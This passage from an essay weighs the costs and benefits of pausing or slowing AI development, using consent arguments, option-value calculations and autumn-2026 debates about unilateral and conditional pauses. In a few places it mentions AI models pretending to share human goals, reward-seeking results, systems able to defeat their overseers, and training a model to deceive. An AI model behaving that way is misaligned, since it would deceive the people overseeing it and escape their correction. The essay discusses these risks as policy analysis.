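Haggstrom's main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to say that these people misunderstand their own interests.

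Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism of the surgery comparison. In Bostrom's model, a planner decides when to operate by adding up years of healthy life, without considering the patient's own wishes. People may, for example, want their children to be happy, or want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for family, but argues that people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly offsets their concern for their children and grandchildren.

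Delaying AI also affects people without their consent. A woman dying of cancer has not agreed to wait ten years so that younger people can be safer. Anyone who thinks imposing a new risk is worse than leaving an existing one in place can still judge development and delay differently, but that judgment relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A majority vote would at least give both groups a say, though an elderly minority might still lose its only chance of a cure.

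### Judging cures and catastrophes by the same standard

The argument from lost lives corrects a real mistake. Someone who says that even a 1 percent risk of extinction is unacceptable may be treating delay as harmless, because ordinary deaths are familiar and nobody seems to have caused them. The FDA's critics found the same mistake in drug approval. Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, asks whether AI really could cure cancer. He calls the prospect powerful and seductive, because if it could, anyone who slowed AI would in effect be letting people die.

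In June 2026, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Her mother developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson's former mentor Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent.

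Pierson still hopes for delays, partly because she doesn't expect a cure soon. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, but cancer researchers have limited data, and their trials on patients take years and must meet ethical standards. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of existing tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Transformer notes that no drug labelled as an AI discovery has reached the market.

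Her other reason is that powerful AI will affect much more than medicine. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical advances if that gave society time to deal with problems such as unemployment, surveillance and warfare. Teslo (2026) similarly argues in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* that people mainly fear losing their agency and purpose, which a cure would not restore.

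Pierson's choice is good evidence that a person with a lot to gain can reasonably prefer to wait, but it cannot settle the question for a patient with six months to live. Her essay also contains an example that supports the other side. Anthropic at first limited its Fable 5 model's answers to basic questions about biology because it feared that someone would use them to make weapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. This temporary safety measure unintentionally slowed AI in medicine, though Fortune had doubted in 2023 that anyone was seriously calling for such a slowdown.

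In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence now or never building it is a false choice. Researchers can pursue gene therapy, cancer vaccines and specialised medical AI without it. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everybody, including the patients it was meant to save. They also object that nobody has asked sick people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

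Bostrom's model supports their conclusion if the risk is close to 100 percent, and it already allows for waiting, so much of the disagreement is about the probabilities. But their alternatives do reveal a gap in the model. Bostrom calculates what happens if death rates fall without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They would then lose less by waiting 50 years than by waiting ten years at present death rates.

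Brain preservation needs the same scrutiny as other promised cures. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore someone from a well-preserved brain, though nobody has shown that this is possible. Bostrom accepts that current methods may work but points out that hardly anyone uses them. If one in ten people who died during a delay had their brains preserved, and half of those could be revived, the number of lives lost to the delay would fall by only 5 percent.

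Supporters of faster AI development also have a double standard, since they demand more evidence for possible harms than for possible benefits. Barnett notes that nearly every story about AI causing extinction assumes extraordinarily capable AI, which could also cure diseases. That is a good reason to consider both possibilities, but an AI that could develop a cure might not do so, and patients might not receive it. He dismisses the possibility that models are only pretending to share human goals because he sees little evidence for it beyond logical possibility. Yet nobody has cured ageing with AI either, and there is now some evidence of the danger, such as Højmark and colleagues' results on reward-seeking.

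An essay on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z, makes an even more confident claim, that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". That sentence expresses uncertainty only about the benefit, yet the manifesto equates delaying the same benefit with murder.

Barnett has a reason to doubt that delay would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This method works well for faults that people survive, but it cannot correct a mistake that kills everyone. Researchers may still learn a lot from the wide use of weaker systems, which is a stronger argument for releasing those systems than for hurrying towards superintelligence.

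Assumptions about cures can decide whether launching AI now is better than waiting, even when the estimated danger stays the same. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that a year of safety research would reduce this to 9.5 percent, a gain of half a percentage point. If a successful launch is certain to end all deaths at once, the year's delay loses 0.76 points, or about 0.68 after allowing for the 10 percent chance that nobody survives to benefit, so launching now is better. If a successful launch has only an even chance of bringing those cures, the loss falls to 0.34 points and waiting is better.

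## Pausing AI: which mistakes can be undone

The estimates of deaths from delay assume that AI arrives later, not that it never arrives. Supporters of a pause rely on a similar assumption when they point out that people can end an unnecessary pause but cannot undo an extinction. If they are right, this is a reason to lean towards restraint even if harms count no more than benefits of the same size. But people might never end the pause, and if nobody learns anything during it, the pause only postpones the danger.

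### The call to slow down

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* traces how the heads of several leading AI companies came to call for slower development in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future. Dario Amodei then published an essay arguing that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also spoke in favour of slowing down. President Trump refused because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. The Chinese government called the appeals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

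Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, not stop. In a second essay, on November 30, he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees. Lifland, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

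### Would a stop last?

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the people around her worry far too much about over-regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of restraining AI too heavily minuscule compared with those of restraining it too little. She argues that badly designed rules will often just slow AI more than intended, which she considers the less serious mistake. She also sees little risk that a stop would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could do so much for them. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames because they might never get warm again.

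Less than three weeks later, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argued almost the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on better chips in the long run and on growing investment in the short run. A pause would interrupt that growth, and frightened investors would be slow to return, so the result would probably be an AI winter, a period when funding and interest decline.

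That is a good argument for a long delay but a weak one for a permanent one, since chips would keep improving. Suppose that after a pause investors will pay only a hundredth as much for the largest training runs, and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The training run they once paid for becomes affordable again after

2.5 × log₂(100) ≈ 17 years

A legal ban on AI might last longer than a slump. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society will impose a ban with no end date, and compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. Nobody knows whether governments will ever lift those bans while they can still enforce them. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because few people want human cloning, while companies, armies and patients would all press for AI. But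 the officials who could lift an AI ban would have the same personal reason for caution as a drug regulator.

How serious a lasting ban would be also depends on whose loss counts. If a ban has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, the chance that it is still in force after *t* years is 0.98ᵗ, which is 45 percent after 40 years and about 0.004 percent after 500. Such a ban is almost certainly temporary for humanity as a whole, but it has a 45 percent chance of outlasting someone with 40 years left to live. Grace can therefore be right that a stop would end, and the people who fear one can also be right that they might not live to see it end.

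Her claim that bad rules mostly lead to the less serious kind of mistake is weaker. It fits a rule that slows everyone, but a national ban that moves development to less careful companies abroad could increase the danger, and repealing the ban may not restore a lead the country has lost.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) gave a precise reason for patience with irreversible choices, using the example of whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. People can develop a preserved area later, but they cannot restore a developed one. If they expect to learn more about the value of each use, developing now has an extra disadvantage, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. The value of keeping that chance is the option value of waiting. It exists even for someone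 who doesn't mind risk and weighs harms and benefits equally, which makes it the soundest basis for Sunstein's principle about irreversible harm.

Suppose that a new technology is worth 100 if it succeeds, that a disaster costs 1,000, and that never using it is worth zero. The chance of disaster is 5 percent. Using it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

People could instead wait a few years, which costs 10 if the technology is safe. If the wait tells them for certain whether it is safe, they adopt it in the good case and abandon it in the bad one:

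0.95 × (100 − 10) + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as acting. But suppose the wait reveals a coming disaster only one time in ten, and otherwise people go ahead:

0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 40.5

Acting at once is now better, even though the disaster is as irreversible as before. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if it reveals a coming disaster at least 19 percent of the time.

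A wait can also fail by never ending. If it always reveals the truth but has a probability *q* of becoming permanent, it is worth (1 − *q*) × 85.5, which drops below 45 once *q* passes about 47 percent. If the wait is less informative, its value drops below 45 at a lower *q*.

| Chance that the wait reveals a coming disaster | Highest acceptable chance that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
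| 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 19% or less | None |

Waiting can be worthwhile even if people learn nothing from it, as long as they use the time to make the technology safer. The chance of disaster would have to fall from 5 percent to below about 4.1 percent to outweigh what is lost by the delay. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only to the extent that people learn something or make the technology safer in the meantime.

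In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) names three things that safe development depends on: safety progress, risk evaluation, and the ability to restrain capabilities when safety requires it. Restraint provides time, but the value of that time comes mostly from the safety progress and risk evaluation done during it, so a pause that also closed safety laboratories would waste much of it.

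### Why the two sides disagree about permanence

The possibility of a permanent ban matters less when the estimated danger is higher. The table keeps the same payoffs and assumes that waiting always reveals the truth.

| Chance of disaster | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Highest acceptable chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 78 | 88.2 | 12% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 47% |
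| 8% | 12 | 82.8 | 86% |
| 10% | −10 | 81 | 100% |

Above a risk of about 9 percent, even a ban that was certain to be permanent would be better than using the technology now. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped develop the debate method, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). With these payoffs, someone who agrees with him need not care much whether a pause reveals anything.

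The payoffs are also open to dispute. The example makes disaster ten times as bad as success is good, which suits people who count future generations and think humanity could do reasonably well without superintelligence. In Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people now alive, a successful launch gives the average person about 1,360 more years and a failed one takes away 40. If success likewise outweighs disaster, with a gain of 1,000 against a loss of 100, and waiting still means a loss of 10, then at a 5 percent risk acting now is worth 945 and a perfectly informative wait is worth 940.5. Even at a 50 percent risk, waiting is better only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 9 percent.

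wolajacy and Grace therefore need not disagree much about how bans end. If never having superintelligence is nearly as bad as extinction, a small chance of a lasting ban is a serious objection to a pause. If never having it means going on roughly as people do now, even a large chance can be acceptable.

*AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can make sense even if the risk of catastrophe is below 50 percent. The worked example supports this, since waiting is well worth it at 5 percent if the wait is informative. A critic in the same discussion, who thought even 5 percent much too high, feared that early campaigns would discredit the idea of a pause. In the critic's scenario, campaigners would fail to stop GPT-5, nothing terrible would come of it or the next two models, and nobody would listen when a dangerous one arrived.

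Trust is also hard to regain once people stop believing a warning, so the critic can fairly use the irreversibility argument against a pause. But GPT-5 and GPT-6 have since come out, and in September 2026 the heads of AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. The critic's worry applies more strongly to a pause that actually happens, costs a lot of money and appears to have been pointless.

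### Does anybody learn by waiting?

Economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about speed largely because they assume different ways of learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to cause a disaster, and may be unable to switch back once they have adopted it. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't pay for all the damage adopt it too quickly.

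The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators discover harms when people use AI in the real world. Regulators would then learn little by waiting. Faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger when adoption is reversible.

Both results can appear in the worked example. Suppose people try the technology on a small scale, and the trial reveals whether it is safe. If it is, they lose 5 compared with immediate full use. If it isn't, the disaster is a tenth of the usual size, because the trial is contained. The trial is worth

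0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × 100 = 85.25

which is far better than using the technology everywhere at once, and more than twice as good as a wait that seldom reveals anything. But if the disaster spreads beyond the trial and costs the full 1,000, the value falls to 40.25, and the trial is worse than either.

In Jones's model, from the first section, the planner chooses once between adopting AI and doing without it. Waiting is not a choice, so the model cannot include option value. Jones's cutoffs therefore show what level of risk is acceptable when the choice is between now and never. A technology can pass that test and still be premature. In the 5 percent case of the worked example, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting to learn more is better than both.

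For AI, the assumptions of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans probably each describe part of the problem. Widespread use of today's models reveals flattery, fraud, security holes and other faults that people can correct. A pause on stronger models would let that learning continue, but it might not reveal how a system behaves once it can defeat its overseers, because no such system would exist to study. If the most important questions stay open until it is too late, as the headline of Irving's essay puts it, observation alone will not justify a long pause. Researchers would have to use the time to develop better safety methods, and nobody has measured how fast they would do so.

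### When to use a short wait

The blogger Scott Alexander started the most heated part of the autumn argument by asking what to do if a global pause fails. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts the possible strategies into two groups. Plan A is a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades. People would use it either to prepare, for instance through alignment research, or to strengthen it so that it could last indefinitely. The second use matters for the argument about permanence because some supporters of a stop would be happy if it never ended.

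Plan C is for a world in which the race continues. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, perhaps two to six months. They would spend that time doing alignment research with AIs close to superintelligence, then release a system they hoped was aligned just before those rivals caught up.

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, its supporters think that companies and countries worried about AI should stop and that worried employees should resign, whatever anyone else does. He favours working for Plan A, but argues that SURA sacrifices Plan C for a tiny or nonexistent increase in the chance of a global pause.

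He argues for stopping late because a company can use its lead to pause only once, and safety research may achieve more when there are stronger models to study and to help with the work. Suppose a six-month lead yields one unit of safety a month if the company stops now and three if it waits until the last moment. Stopping now yields 6 units and stopping later yields 18. But to get the 18, the company has to recognise the moment, still have its lead, and resist the temptation to carry on. If the chance of its doing all three is less than one in three, stopping now is better. Commercial pressure makes that chance lower than a company is likely to admit.

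In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring during training. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everybody within the next three years, which makes an early pause look wasteful. Mechanize, Barnett's company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

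Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, has a much shorter timeline. He thinks AI will greatly accelerate AI research during 2027, and that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nothing slows its development. In many of the scenarios where the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, he thinks avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, someone who waits for better evidence before supporting a pause may get that evidence too late to pause. Option value can therefore favour acting early to restrain AI as well as waiting to use it.

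In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to accelerating, because companies that consider themselves careful build powerful AI as fast as they can to stay ahead of those they consider careless. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails this test. If three rival companies each believe they are the responsible one, all three will hurry to build a lead, and none may end up with much of a lead to use for safety work.

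Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome therefore rests on Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doubts that they conflict as much in practice as Alexander suggests. He thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, and that although extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, reasonable ones would probably help it on balance. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Like the claim about the arms trader, this is a moral claim about taking part, and it doesn't depend on how much time stopping would gain.

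A conditional pause avoids part of the dispute because it is designed to be reversible. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one leading company stop its capabilities research, or at least its largest training runs, on terms it defines itself. It would move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others did not follow. Suppose the attempt lasts a month and has a one-in-ten chance of getting the others to pause too. Nine times out of ten the company loses a month of its lead, so the attempt is worthwhile if a joint pause is worth more to it than nine months of lead, as it probably would be to anyone who takes the danger seriously.

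The weak point of a conditional pause is the decision to resume. Irving himself argues that persuading a company to pause conditionally is not necessarily easier than persuading it to simply pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend. A company that wanted to resume could easily conclude that no rival was following its lead.

### How much time restraint buys

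Even deliberate restraint by a whole company may gain little time. Lifland's group estimates from its model that if a company delays one large training run by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. By the same estimates, a rule that companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. If that applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

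A single researcher's pause has an even smaller effect. Suppose 5,000 people do similar capabilities research, and one of them stops for a year. The field loses at most 1/5,000 of that year's progress, which is a delay of less than two hours. Nobody will learn much about the dangers of AI in that time. One person who cancels a project therefore doesn't gain the option value of a worldwide pause, though people who hold back out of caution often reason as if they did. Cancelling a safety project is even less like a worldwide pause, because capabilities research continues while the safety researcher waits.

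Publication is different, because the researcher controls the irreversible step. Suppose publishing a method is worth 10 if nobody misuses it and costs 100 if somebody does, with a 5 percent chance of misuse. Publishing now is worth 4.5. A three-month delay costs 1 if the method is harmless. If colleagues spend those months trying to misuse the method and would discover half of the serious problems, the delay raises the value to

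0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 6.05

If the researcher holds the paper for three months and learns nothing new, the value falls to 3.55. The researcher should therefore name the test or expected event that could change the decision, because without one, delaying publication loses value and provides no option value.

Running a project and deciding afterwards whether to publish usually keeps more choices open than cancelling it, because the researcher can still stop partway or withhold the result. Cancelling can be hard to reverse, since the team finds other work and the funder spends the money elsewhere. wolajacy fears that a pause would do the same to the whole industry. The main exception is research that is dangerous to carry out, such as training a very capable model to deceive.

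A safety project can also change what others learn by waiting. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether money and effort should go to alignment or to a slowdown, and ended up agreeing on much more than they had at the start. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists among their points that some alignment work may do net harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, so that people see fewer warnings and become less cautious.

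In the worked example, suppose waiting would reveal a coming disaster half the time, which makes waiting worth 60.5. A project then lowers the chance of disaster from 5 to 4 percent, but by removing the visible symptoms it also lowers the chance of spotting a disaster in advance from 50 to 20 percent. Waiting is now worth 54.4 and acting at once 56, so the best available choice has fallen from 60.5 to 56 even though the technology is safer. Deliberately leaving faults in place to frighten people would be reckless, and Barlark reports that the exchange compares it to playing chicken with the headlights off. It would be better to record how models behaved before each fix, so that the evidence is still available afterward.

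When one person stops working on AI, the public signal can matter more than the lost labour. The September appeals followed Coxon's resignation, and Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. But Coxon may not have caused the appeals, since Amodei may already have been planning his essay. Barlark describes a proposal, from an exchange between Herd and cousin_it, that ideally fewer than 5 percent of the laboratories' alignment staff and a larger share of their capabilities staff would resign loudly. If every worried employee left, the laboratories would have only optimists on staff.

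A resignation is itself hard to reverse. An employee who leaves gives up access, influence and probably the chance to return, while one who stays can still resign next year, perhaps with better evidence. But that evidence is useful only if it would lead them to leave, and next year may be too late if Jurkovic is right about the schedule.
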